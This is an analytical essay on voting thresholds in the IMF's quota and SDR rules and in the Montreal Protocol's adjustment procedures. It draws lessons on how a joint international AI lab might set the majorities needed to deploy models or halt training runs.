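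Using vote shares from 1999, Leech calculated the Banzhaf index for the IMF's 178 members and its 24 executive directors, and Coleman's measures for the members only. Among the members, the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes but scored 25.4 percent on the Banzhaf index under simple majority. Its score fell to 8.2 percent at a threshold of 70 percent and to 3.6 percent at 85 percent. Japan, with 6.3 percent of the votes, had nearly the same score at that threshold. Austria, with 0.9 percent of the votes, rose from 0.8 percent under simple majority to 1.35 percent at 85 percent.

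The Coleman measures changed even more:

| Majority required | Combinations that pass | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent | Japan's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 76 percent | 76 percent | 17 percent | 17 percent |
| 70 percent | 3.2 percent | 99.99 percent | 3.3 percent | 79 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 85 percent | 0.0012 percent | 100 percent | 0.0012 percent | 99.8 percent | 0.0012 percent |

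Leech concludes that Keynes was right. The United States keeps its veto at 85 percent but loses nearly all its power to get proposals passed. He therefore recommends that the Fund use simple majorities for all decisions, and says the United States should support this if it wants more influence. He also calculates that, for its Banzhaf score to match its actual 17.55 percent share of the votes, the United States would need about 14 percent of the votes under simple majority and almost 70 percent under the 85 percent rule.

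Only about one combination of votes in 80,000 passes at 85 percent, but this isn't the share of proposals that the Fund can pass. Leech gives every combination of yes and no votes the same weight, as if each government tossed a coin. Real governments negotiate first and tend to bring a proposal to a vote when they expect it to pass. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticized this kind of index for ignoring what governments want. Leech replies that the indices are a tool for designing institutions and aren't meant to model behavior.

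That reply works for the comparison between thresholds. A higher threshold does make proposals harder to pass and leaves the largest member with less power to initiate them. The reply works less well for the comparison between the United States and Japan. If countries vote at random, a coalition that reaches 85 percent usually has very few votes to spare, so losing Japan would almost always bring it below the threshold. But the United States can block a proposal that every other country supports, and Japan can't. In the table, this difference appears as 99.8 versus 100 percent, which greatly understates how much it matters in practice.

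Leech also assumes that each country votes independently, and leaves informal voting groups for other work. If the EU states always voted together, they would be the largest voter in the Fund, and the American scores would change at every threshold.

### Why a member might want the veto anyway

A government that understands all this might still prefer 85 percent because it cares more about preventing bad decisions than about winning support for good ones, particularly if it likes things as they are. The United States already has the most votes in the Fund, and a change of quotas is more likely to reduce its share than to increase it, so on quotas it may value the power to prevent a decision far more than the power to initiate one. Leech's measures show how much each threshold reduces one kind of power and increases the other, but not which kind a government should want more.

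Whether a high threshold suits a member depends on what happens when a vote fails. Suppose a joint lab needs 85 percent of the votes to deploy a model, and one government has 16 percent. If this government worries mainly about unsafe deployment, the threshold suits it, because the model can't be deployed without its agreement. But if the lab also needs 85 percent to halt a training run already under way, the same government needs another 69 percent to stop the run, and any other member with 16 percent can block the halt. The government would then be in the position Keynes described, able to veto changes but with little power to make them.

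### Two quota increases that waited for Washington

The IMF's quota reforms show how the 85 percent rule works in practice. The governors agreed on a reform in 2010, under the Fourteenth General Review of Quotas, but it took effect only in January 2016, a few weeks after the US Congress approved it. Even then, some countries had not accepted their own quota increases. The IMF's *Policy Papers* (2016) include a proposal to give them until the end of 2016, and two still had not consented by October 2025.

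The governors approved the next increase, under the Sixteenth General Review, on 15 December 2023. It would raise every member's quota by 50 percent, bringing the total from about SDR 476 billion to about SDR 715 billion. The resolution could not have passed without American support, because the other members had only about 83.5 percent of the votes and it needed 85 percent.

After the governors' vote, members with at least 85 percent of total quotas, as they stood in November 2023, still had to consent in writing before the increase could take effect. The 85 percent threshold thus applied twice, first to votes and then to quotas. The Fund also borrows from a group of members under a standing arrangement, the New Arrangements to Borrow, which it planned to shrink as quotas grew. As a further condition, lenders with 90 percent of the credit had to agree to the reduction.

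The consents came in slowly, and mostly from smaller members:

| Date | Members that had consented | Their share of quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | 109 | 70.22 percent |
| 29 October 2025 | 132 | 72.78 percent |

The first row comes from the IMF's May 2025 paper on the deadline and the second from its November paper. In those six months 23 more countries consented, but they added only 2.56 percentage points. The Fund still needed 12.22 points, and the 59 members that had not consented held 27.22. One of them was the United States, which has more than 15 percent of quotas, so the increase could not take effect without its consent. The United States was also one of the two lenders that had yet to agree to the smaller borrowing arrangement. The 38 that had agreed held 83.9 percent of the credit.

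According to the IMF, three of the members that had not consented, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, were unable to do so at that stage. Their quotas still counted in the total, so their missing consent had the same effect as a refusal. A lab that measures majorities against all members' votes could have the same problem if a member had no recognized government or could not give instructions in time.

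The delay does not seem to come from outright opposition by the American government. The proposal went to Congress under President Trump, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* that in April 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States remained committed to a "strong, quota-based" Fund, and the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase. But the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the Fund and the World Bank, noted the same month that the United States had still not ratified the increase.

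On 8 May 2026 the Fund's Executive Board gave members six more months, until 15 November 2026, to consent to the quota increase, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). This was the fourth such extension. In October Bessent repeated his commitment to a quota-based Fund but also said that the Fund had enough resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The increase still needed American consent nearly three years after the governors had approved it.

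In both reforms, Congress partly controlled the veto. A lab's founders should therefore find out which decisions a member's representative can make alone and which need a law or a budget at home. A representative's vote for a decision guarantees very little if a legislature has to act before the decision takes effect.

The United States alone could not have let the proposal expire, though, because extending the deadline takes only a majority of the votes cast. The rule therefore makes it much easier to keep a quota increase pending than to put it into effect. The extensions saved the members from negotiating the whole package again, but also let them postpone the question every six months, and after four extensions they had not reached a decision.

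The wait did little immediate harm, because the Fund had other money. It kept most of its agreements to borrow from individual countries in place until the quota increase could take effect, and its staff said in 2025 that it had adequate resources. If the delay had caused a sudden loss of lending capacity, Congress would have faced more pressure to decide. A lab that relied on new contributions to pay its security staff might not be able to wait three years.

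The 50 percent increase was also an easy reform because it left each member's share of the votes unchanged. Brazil wants to redistribute votes, but the Brazilian report says that this makes no progress because the countries with the most power don't want to give any up. It points out that Japan still has a slightly larger share than China. A statement by the chair of the IMF's ministerial committee (IMF, 2026) says that future reforms should be "gradual" and "widely acceptable", which the 85 percent rule already more or less requires.

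The distribution of votes has still changed under this rule. China's share rose from 2.2 percent in 1999 to about 6.1 percent today, while the American share fell by only about one point and stayed above 15 percent.

### How the Executive Board decides without voting

The Executive Board runs the Fund from day to day. In 1999 it had 24 directors. The five largest members appointed one each, and the other members elected the remaining 19, mostly in groups. A director who represents a group must cast all the group's votes together, even if the countries disagree. Italy, for instance, had 3.3 percent of the votes, but the Italian director cast 4.27 percent on behalf of a group of mostly Mediterranean countries.

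The directors rarely vote, though. Leech says that they avoid formal votes because a contested one would be confrontational, and that they try to reach a consensus through discussion. They can also decide without discussion. The extensions for the Sixteenth Review passed on what the Fund calls a "lapse of time" basis, meaning that a proposal takes effect on a set date unless a director asks to discuss it.

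Leech argues that voting shares still matter because everyone present knows how a vote would go. In his 1999 figures, the eight directors with the most votes had about 54 percent, enough to pass an ordinary decision against the other sixteen. For decisions requiring 70 percent, the American, Japanese and German directors together had 29.97 percent, just short of what they needed to block. Any one of the other 21 directors could have made up the difference. For decisions requiring 85 percent, the Japanese, German and French directors could have blocked a proposal without the United States, with 17.5 percent.

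A director who knows these totals can tell whether an objection is likely to stop a proposal or only delay it, and the others can decide whether the objection is worth a concession. This account of the Board is plausible, but Leech studied its rules and not its discussions, so he doesn't show that its decisions follow the votes. That would be hard to show from voting records, because directors may never vote on a proposal they expect to fail. To find out later whether its thresholds had blocked something important, a joint lab would have to record the proposals that members withdrew and the objections that led them to do so.

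## Requiring more votes to expand than to cut back: the IMF's special drawing rights

The IMF's rules on special drawing rights (SDRs), unlike its rules on quotas and voting rights, make it easier to slow down an agreed allocation than to start one or speed it up.

### Why some governments feared creating too many

A country's reserves are the gold and foreign money it can use to support its currency. In the 1960s many governments expected the world to run short of reserves. Most new reserves came from American deficits, which left other countries holding dollars, and some of those countries no longer wanted more. *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (Gold 1969) explains that newly mined gold did not help either, because speculators and hoarders were buying so much of it.

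The SDR was meant to fill the gap. The Fund credits SDRs to each participating country in proportion to its quota, and the country deposits nothing in return. A country that needs foreign money can hand over SDRs to another country the Fund designates, and that country must provide currency in exchange.

Each new SDR therefore gives a government a claim on the currency of countries with strong reserves, without the conditions usually attached to the Fund's loans. Gold reports that some governments feared this would encourage countries to prolong their deficits. They wanted the new asset to resemble credit, while others wanted a "unit" that countries could use as freely as gold. The name was a concession to the first group, since "drawing" was already the usual term for buying currency from the Fund.

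The IMF's Articles protect the countries that provide the currency in two other ways. A country can stop accepting SDRs once it holds three times the amount the Fund has allocated to it. It can also decline an allocation if its governor did not vote for the allocation and it gives written notice beforehand. Declining also keeps down the amount it must later accept from others.

### What Article XVIII makes easier

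The Fund plans SDR allocations and cancellations for "basic periods", which normally last five years. During a period it can allocate SDRs, usually once a year, as a percentage of each participant's quota. It can also cancel a percentage of the SDRs it has allocated so far. If the members do not reach an agreement, the Fund creates no SDRs in that period.

The Managing Director, who heads the Fund's staff, must consult the participants and find "broad support" before making a proposal. The Executive Board must then agree, and the Board of Governors makes the final decision. Under section 4(d) of Article XVIII, the governors need 85 percent of the total voting power to allocate or cancel SDRs, or to revise the plan partway through a period because of "unexpected major developments". The only exception is a revision that lowers the rate of allocation.

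Section 4(d) doesn't specify a majority for the exempted decision, so the Fund's ordinary rule in Article XII applies, which requires a majority of the votes cast. The exception is easy to overlook. The IMF Legal Department's list of special majorities gives 85 percent for "Allocation of SDRs" and doesn't mention the exception.

It is also quite narrow, as a list of related decisions makes clear:

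| Decision | Majority |
|---|---|
| Allocate SDRs for a period | 85 percent of total voting power |
| Raise the rate of allocation during the period | 85 percent of total voting power |
| Lower the rate of allocation during the period | Majority of votes cast |
| Leave more time between allocations | 85 percent of total voting power |
| Cancel existing SDRs | 85 percent of total voting power |
| Slow down a cancellation already under way | 85 percent of total voting power |

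Suppose the Fund agrees to allocate SDRs worth 10 percent of quotas every year for five years. After two years, prices start rising much faster than expected, and a group with 55 percent of the votes wants to create fewer SDRs. If the Managing Director proposes a cut, the group can lower the rate to 4 percent for the remaining three years. The Fund then allocates SDRs worth 32 percent of quotas over the five years instead of 50 percent.

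The group can do very little else by itself. It could not have started the allocation, and it can't cancel the SDRs from the first two years. If it later regrets the cut, it needs 85 percent of the vote to restore the original rate, so any members with more than 15 percent can keep the lower rate until the period ends.

Lowering the rate and leaving more time between allocations both slow the creation of SDRs, but in the table only the first has the lower threshold, because the exception covers cuts to the rate and not every way of slowing allocations. The exception also doesn't specify whether a cut to zero counts as a "decrease". It probably does, though opponents could argue that this would end the allocation rather than slow it. If a lab wants a simple majority to be able to reduce the computing power for a training run, its rules should specify whether "reduce" includes switching it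 off.

The high threshold for cancellation makes more sense. Suppose a country has received SDR 100 million and spent 80 million, and the Fund then cancels half of all allocations. The country owes 50 million but holds only 20 million, so it has to acquire another 30 million as soon as its reserves permit. Cancellation would therefore fall hardest on countries that had spent their SDRs, probably because they needed the money. Lowering the rate of future allocations doesn't take away any SDRs that a country already has.

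The rule on emergencies follows the same logic. The Executive Board needs 85 percent of the vote to suspend SDR transactions, which would leave countries holding an asset they couldn't use. The amendment that created the SDR, reproduced in the New Zealand Parliament's *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* (1968), required the Board to be unanimous and limited a suspension to 120 days. The limit is now a year.

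But this protection seems to have a gap. Article XXV lets the governors liquidate the Fund's SDR Department and sets no special majority for doing so. On the text alone, a majority of the votes cast could end the whole scheme, although cancelling a tenth of the SDRs would take 85 percent. The same article lets the Executive Board temporarily suspend allocations and transactions if it decides in an emergency that liquidation may be necessary, again with no special majority. The drafters may not have worried about this because liquidation would be drastic, requiring every participant to settle its account. Still, a high threshold for cutting back a scheme offers less protection if ending it takes fewer votes.

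The Articles are more careful about classification. Only participants vote on matters that concern SDRs alone, but the whole membership decides which matters those are, under the ordinary rules for the Fund's other business. Gold says the drafters had to avoid a "logical impasse" like the one in the Security Council, where members argued over how to vote on which voting rule applied.

### Where the exception came from

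The Fund and the Group of Ten, countries that had agreed to lend the Fund money, discussed a new reserve asset for about five years. The Group's finance ministers and central bank governors agreed on an outline in London on 26 August 1967, according to the U.S. State Department's *141. Editorial Note*. The Fund's governors approved an outline in Rio de Janeiro that September and asked the Executive Directors to turn it into an amendment. The ministers met again in Stockholm in March 1968. The Department's *193. Editorial Note* says the main issue there was what kind of asset the SDR had become in the drafts. By the time the Fund's governors approved the amendment in May, section 4(d) contained the exception in almost the same words as today.

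It isn't clear who asked for it. The State Department's note on the London meeting doesn't cover voting, but it mentions two records that might show who did: a 32-page report of the meeting by George Willis and handwritten notes by Francis Bator, both in the Johnson Library.

The exception may have come from governments worried about inflation, but it protected them less than the 85 percent rule did. A group with 16 percent of the votes could block an allocation at the outset, but once it had agreed to one, it needed a majority of the votes cast to slow it down. The exception mainly helps a majority that changes its mind, since a minority of creditor countries would still need allies to slow an allocation.

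The 1968 amendment also contains a different kind of variable threshold, for changing the rate the Fund pays members for the use of their currency. The rate started at 1.5 percent a year, and the Fund could move it anywhere between 1 and 2 percent by an ordinary decision. Setting it outside that range took three-quarters of total voting power. The threshold depended on how far members wanted to move the rate, regardless of direction. A lab could use the same design for computing power, with a simple majority for small changes and a larger one for anything outside an agreed range.

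### Four allocations and no known cut

The Fund has made four general allocations of SDRs, in 1970–72, 1979–81, 2009 and 2021. The governors approved the first on 3 October 1969, according to the IMF's *Allocation of Special Drawing Rights and Proposed Increase in Fund Quotas* (1970), and the Fund distributed SDR 9.3 billion in three yearly installments. The 2009 allocation was worth about $250 billion. The August 2021 allocation, made during the Covid-19 pandemic, was worth $650 billion, and ActionAid USA's *SDRs Playbook* (2026) describes it as the latest.

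The Fund seems never to have used the exception for a lower rate. It had few opportunities, because only the first two allocations were spread over several years. In 2009 and 2021 the governors approved single allocations, of about 74 percent and 96 percent of quotas, each to be made 21 days after the resolution took effect. After that, no installments remained for a majority to reduce, and taking the SDRs back would have required 85 percent of the votes.

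In the IMF's *Allocation of Special Drawing Rights for the Ninth Basic Period* (2009), the Managing Director argued for making the whole allocation at once because countries needed the money immediately and spreading it out would weaken the response to the financial crisis. Nothing in the proposal suggests that this was meant to prevent a later cut, but it had that effect.

Any rule that makes slowing down easier than speeding up works only on things that happen gradually, which is a serious weakness. If a lab's members approved computing power for a training run in stages, a majority could reduce the later stages. But the rule would be useless once the members had voted to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) and people had downloaded them.

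Even when the Fund allocated SDRs in installments, a cut was unlikely. An allocation needs the support of members with at least 85 percent of the votes. If everyone votes, supporters with more than 35 percent of the total votes would have to change their minds before a majority favored a lower rate. That would take a big surprise, which is roughly what the Articles mean by "unexpected major developments".

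The lack of cuts is therefore little evidence of whether the exception was worth having. It may have reassured governments that were reluctant to commit for five years, or it may have made no difference. Perhaps a majority never wanted a cut, or wanted one but couldn't get it proposed. The record is weak evidence against the fear that an easy way to cut back would make every agreement unstable, and it comes from only two allocations half a century ago.

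The default did far more to limit the supply of SDRs. The Fund made no general allocation in the 28 years between the second and the third. Members content with the existing supply didn't have to win a vote to keep it, because any new allocation required 85 percent of the vote.

### Getting a proposal made

In June 2006 the Managing Director declined to propose an allocation for the coming period. According to the IMF's account three years later, the world economy was growing strongly, countries were adding to their reserves quickly, and there was no evidence of broad support for an allocation. In such a case the Articles require the Managing Director to report to both boards. A similar rule would help a joint AI lab keep track of measures that never reached a vote.

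The financial crisis changed the Managing Director's judgment. In April 2009 the Fund's ministerial committee called for an allocation of $250 billion. The staff estimated that 118 emerging and developing countries would need between $400 billion and $900 billion in additional reserves over the next five years, and that the allocation would give such countries nearly $100 billion. The staff also expected little effect on inflation, because the allocation was only about a third of one percent of world output. The Executive Board concurred in July, which required a majority of the votes cast, and the governors had until 7 August to vote by message. The process took about four months.

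An allocation took much longer in the pandemic than in 2009. Campaigners, academics and some governments began calling for one in March 2020, but according to the Bretton Woods Project (2021), the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, blocked it that year. The group was critical of the Fund's response, and its briefing doesn't describe a formal vote. Given the American veto, a Managing Director who knew the United States was opposed would have had little reason to propose an allocation. The Fund approved the $650 billion allocation in August 2021, about 17 months after the calls began and seven months after a new American administration took office. The threshold was the same as in 2009, so the American position probably explains much of the difference in speed.

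The need for a proposal also restricts members that want to create fewer SDRs. The group with 55 percent in the earlier example has enough votes to lower the rate, but it can't put a cut to the governors itself. It can use its majority on either board to request a proposal, but the Managing Director then has six months to respond and may report that no proposal has broad support. The Articles give no figure for "broad", and a Managing Director might reasonably think that 55 percent isn't enough. In that case, the Managing Director decides how much support a cut needs in practice, and it is more than section 4(d) requires.

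The Executive Board can dismiss the Managing Director by an ordinary decision, which gives a majority some leverage. But this is a clumsy and slow way to get a proposal. A delay of several months may do little harm when the decision is about SDRs, but it could make the right to halt a potentially dangerous training run by simple majority worthless.

A lab could avoid the problem by letting a minority of its members force a vote on a halt within a day or so. The IMF similarly lets any fifteen members, or members with a quarter of total voting power, require the Board of Governors to meet. But the governors still can't change the rate of SDR allocations without a proposal from the Managing Director.

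## Tightening limits faster than they can be loosened: the Montreal Protocol

Only one of the Montreal Protocol's limits ever took more votes to loosen than to tighten, and only for about two years, although people sometimes describe the whole treaty this way. The rule was in the 1987 text, and the parties dropped it in 1990 without having used it. The IMF's members also seem never to have used their easier rule for lowering the rate of SDR allocations. The Protocol now requires the same majority to tighten a limit as to loosen it. Its limits still became far stricter than the founders had planned, but the unused rule can't be the reason.

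### The special rule for halving CFCs

The 1987 text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), set a timetable for limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries had to hold their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. For halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, the text required only a freeze.

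Only the halving had the special rule, in Article 2(4). Other changes to the limits went through the adjustment procedure in Article 2(9), which also took two-thirds of the parties voting but had a lower test for their consumption:

| Proposal | Consumption its supporters need | Consumption that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the halving | At least two-thirds | More than one-third |
| Make a further cut | At least half | More than half |

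Suppose the treaty has 60 parties and ten of them account for 40 percent of consumption. If the other fifty vote to cancel the halving, they have enough votes but only 60 percent of consumption, so the halving goes ahead. If the same fifty vote for a further cut, 60 percent of consumption is enough, so the ten can't block it by their consumption alone.

The difference mattered only to a bloc with between a third and a half of total consumption. A smaller bloc couldn't use its consumption to block either proposal, and a larger one could block both. Any group with more than a third of the votes could also block both, however little it consumed.

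The voting test counted supporters as a share of the parties present and voting, but the consumption test measured their consumption as a share of what *all* the parties consumed. A small country's absence therefore had no effect on the count, while a large consumer's absence made the proposal harder to pass because its consumption was still included in the total.

Weighting votes by consumption also gave the most influence to the countries with the most to give up. The text didn't specify which year's consumption counted. If it was the latest year's, a country that cut quickly would have lost influence to countries that didn't. A lab that weighted votes by each member's use of computing power would have the same problem when voting on limits to that use.

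### Whether an adjustment could loosen a limit

Article 2(9) let the parties decide on "further adjustments and reductions" from 1986 levels. The drafters listed reductions separately, so an adjustment could presumably loosen a limit, although "further" suggests that they mainly had stricter limits in mind.

This left a gap in the protection for the halving. Suppose parties with 60 percent of consumption had wanted to replace the 50 percent cut with a 30 percent cut. Their share would have been too small to cancel the halving under Article 2(4), but large enough for an adjustment. Whoever classified the proposal as a cancellation or an adjustment would have decided whether it could pass, as in the Security Council.

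The question never came to a vote. At their second meeting, in London in June 1990, the parties used the adjustment procedure to replace the halving with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. The new text, in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), left out the clause allowing the parties to decide otherwise. The parties had therefore used a procedure with a lower threshold to remove a rule that set a higher one. Everyone agreed to the change, so nobody had to ask whether the procedure could be used this way. If a lab wants a special majority to protect some limit, its founding agreement should require the same majority to remove that protection.

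The London adjustment also loosened one step in exchange for much larger cuts later. It dropped the 20 percent cut due in July 1993, so the limit stayed at the 1986 level until a 50 percent cut in 1995. (The new text set a limit of 150 percent of the 1986 level for July 1991 to December 1992, but that period was 18 months long, so the annual rate was unchanged.)

In 2018 the parties adopted an adjustment that only loosened limits. The official notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), cites Article 2(9) as the basis for the adjustment, so in practice the procedure can be used to loosen limits as well as tighten them.

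The treaty still favors strict limits in two ways. First, the timetable gets stricter by default, so those who want to keep an agreed end date only have to block a change. Second, Article 2(11) lets any country adopt stricter limits than the treaty requires without a vote, though it needs other countries' agreement to adopt looser ones.

### What the London Amendment changed

At the London meeting, the parties also agreed to replace the consumption test in Article 2(9) with the two group majorities, and kept the overall two-thirds majority. The first group is the developing countries that qualify under Article 5. In the 1987 text, those were countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person, and they could delay each limit by ten years. They had many votes but little weight in the consumption test.

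Suppose again that there are 60 parties and all of them vote on a further cut. Two large industrial countries account for 55 percent of consumption, 22 other industrial countries for 35 percent, and 36 developing countries for 10 percent.

| Who objects | 1987 rule | London rule |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest consumers | Can block by themselves | Need ten allies among the other industrial countries |
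| The 22 other industrial countries | 21 of them can block | 12 of them can block |
| The 36 developing countries | 21 of them can block | 18 of them can block |

The two largest consumers lose their veto. Developing countries need slightly fewer objectors than before to block a decision, but the change helps them more when they want to pass one. For example, a longer timetable for themselves no longer requires the support of countries with half the world's consumption, only that of most industrial countries.

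The industrial countries also gained protection from being outvoted. Nearly every developing country was likely to join eventually, and together they might then have more than two-thirds of the votes. Without a consumption test or group majorities, the developing countries could have changed the limits over the objections of every industrial country.

Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP, told the London meeting that 100 UN members had still not joined the protocol and that two of them made up over a third of mankind. He meant China and India, which attended as non-parties. After the parties adopted the amendment, India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese colleague said they would recommend it to their governments. UNEP's summary does not record either of them mentioning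 the voting rule. The amendment also created a fund for developing countries, which probably mattered more to them.

The new voting rule applied only to countries that ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) therefore prints the old consumption test and the new group majorities side by side. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993. Until the remaining parties ratified it, the treaty had two voting rules for the same decision. If someone had called a vote on the adjustments at the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, the parties would first have had to work out which rule applied. A lab can avoid this by having any change to its voting rules take effect for all members on the same day.

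### From assessment to binding limit

An adjustment goes through five steps:

1. Expert panels report on the science, the available technology and the costs. The parties have had to assess the limits at least every four years since 1990, and an adjustment must rest on such an assessment.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
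3. At the meeting, the parties make "every effort" to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort, with the majorities described above.
5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty, notifies the parties. The adjustment binds them all six months later, unless the decision sets another date.

The treaty gives no official the IMF Managing Director's power to withhold a proposal. Micronesia, whose consumption is very small, was among the first countries to campaign for the 2007 adjustment.

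A country that votes no or stays away is bound like the others. According to IISD's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018), 144 parties attended the meeting in Quito that approved the 2018 adjustment. If all had voted, 96 parties, fewer than half of the treaty's members, could have bound every member, provided they included a majority of each group.

This is unusual. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, finds that such treaties have become easier to change but generally let states avoid changes they haven't agreed to. Members of the same treaty can therefore have different obligations.

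The last step usually takes a little longer than six months, because the UN has to send out the notice first. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting. The 1992 adjustments took ten months and the 2018 ones took seven.

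A new limit normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, because it needs six months' notice before the meeting and a six-month wait afterwards. The parties can shorten the wait in the decision itself, but the treaty has no exception to the notice period. A year is reasonable when factories have to change what they make. A lab could use a similar procedure to set its yearly budget of computing power, but it would be too slow for stopping a run that looks dangerous today.

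### Amendments bind only the countries that ratify them

The parties can adjust the limits only on chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, without separate majorities in the two groups. An amendment is therefore easier to adopt than an adjustment, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

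At the London meeting, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The adjustments bound every party after eight months. The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and some other CFCs, took more than two years to enter into force and then bound only the countries that had ratified it.

The parties adopted the best-known amendment in Kigali in 2016. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-destroying gases. HFCs warm the climate but don't harm the ozone layer, so the parties could not have covered them by voting to adjust the old limits. They used the Vienna Convention procedure instead, as shown in the decision reproduced in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The amendment entered into force in January 2019, the United States ratified it in 2022, and 172 countries had done so by January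 2026. Ratification has been a regular concern, with UNEP listing about thirty decisions on the status of amendments from 1991 to 2025.

Once a chemical is on the list, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* shows that the amendment also lets them adjust the figures for how much each gas warms the climate, which determine how much of each gas a country can use. The HFC limits apply only to countries that have ratified the amendment, but a government that ratifies accepts later changes that it may vote against.

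For a lab, the same division would let members vote on the size of training runs but require each government's consent to a new kind of activity, such as military work. The founders would still have to decide what counts as new. This is fairly easy under the Protocol, because it lists the chemicals it controls.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the last in 2018. The details for 1995, 1997 and 1999 come from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also includes the 1997 and 1999 texts. The details for 2018 come from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. Methyl bromide is a pesticide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are substitutes for CFCs that are less damaging to the ozone layer.

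| Year | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 | No 20 percent CFC cut in 1993; exemption for essential uses of halons |
| 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996, halons by 1994 | Exemption for essential uses of CFCs |
| 1995 | Methyl bromide to end by 2010; developing countries to end HCFCs by 2040 | Exemption for "critical agricultural uses" of methyl bromide |
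| 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries | Exemption widened to "critical uses" |
| 1999 | End dates for the CFCs, halons and methyl bromide that industrial countries still made for developing ones | Nothing obvious |
| 2007 | Developing countries to end most HCFC use by 2030 | Small allowance for servicing old equipment |
| 2018 | Nothing | More permitted uses of HCFCs |

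The end dates apply to industrial countries unless the table lists another group. Six of the seven rounds made the limits stricter overall, and most of these also created or widened an exception. The parties seem to have agreed more easily on an early date when they could exempt the few uses that would be hardest to replace.

The parties adopted the adjustments of 1990 and 2007 by consensus. The texts of the other five don't mention a vote, though they wouldn't necessarily record one. No adjustment is known to have passed over a country's objection, so the double majority of 1990 and the consumption test before it both seem to be untested.

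In 1990, consensus produced a slower timetable than some governments wanted. The Ozone Secretariat names thirteen that declared they would end CFCs by 1997 at the latest. The European Commission joined them and said it had accepted the slower timetable reluctantly. But a vote might not have produced a faster one. Even if all twelve Community members agreed with the Commission, the group would have had only 21 governments, short of the 36 needed for two-thirds of the 54 parties at the meeting, though others may have shared its view without signing the declaration. In 1992, the parties agreed on 1996, a year earlier than the thirteen had asked for.

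### Exemptions instead of weaker limits

The clause on halving CFCs gave the parties an all-or-nothing choice between letting the cut apply and deciding otherwise. The London text on halons introduced more flexible wording, under which the limit applies "save to the extent that" the parties permit what is necessary for essential uses. The parties could now exempt one use and keep the limit for everything else.

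At first an essential use had to be one "for which no adequate alternatives are available". The 1992 wording dropped this condition and covered any uses "agreed by them to be essential", so the parties' agreement became the only test. The best-known essential use came to be CFCs in asthma inhalers.

None of these clauses specifies a majority. Exemptions aren't adjustments, so as the text is written they don't need separate majorities in the two groups, six months' notice or a six-month wait. An exemption may be easier to get than a formal change to the limit, even though it lets countries use more of the same chemical. The 1987 rule on the halving was meant to have the opposite effect.

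Even with exemptions, the limit applies unless the parties agree that a use is essential. The London text also required them to review their decisions on halons at later meetings, where they could end an exemption if a substitute had appeared.

Some exemptions don't need a decision by the parties. The limits on methyl bromide exclude what countries use to treat goods for quarantine or before shipment. Many of the limits also allowed industrial countries to produce an extra 10 or 15 percent of their base-year level to supply developing countries. The parties didn't set end dates for most of that extra production until 1999.

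The 2018 adjustment was a narrow loosening that combined a fixed list of exceptions with a general clause. Industrial countries had to stop using HCFCs by 2020, apart from a small allowance for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties extended the allowance to existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for rocket engines and sprays for treating burns, without raising the amount. They also added an essential-use clause, which could permit use beyond the allowance. According to UNEP's record of the decision, the treaty's technical panel had found that some of these needs would continue after 2020.

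A lab could pause training in the same way. Its members could stop all large runs and permit particular ones, such as those that test safety methods. The agreement would need to state the majority required to permit a run, because a simple majority that could exempt any run could end the pause by exempting them all.

### Why the limits kept falling

It is hard to credit the voting thresholds with much of this, because the parties seem never to have voted on an adjustment. The usual reply is that the possibility of a vote changes how countries negotiate. David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, makes this argument in Eco-Business' *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* A government that knows it can lose has a reason to offer a compromise first.

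The talks on a plastics treaty offer some support for his view. In Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia and several other countries objected to a rule that would have allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Negotiators spent two of their five days on the question and then set it aside. The talks ended without a treaty in August 2025, after a small group resisted any limit on production.

But plastic is also much harder to give up than CFCs, and oil producers have a lot to lose from limits on it. According to the article, a vote probably could not have closed the gap. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, an environmental justice group, worries that countries on the losing side would leave.

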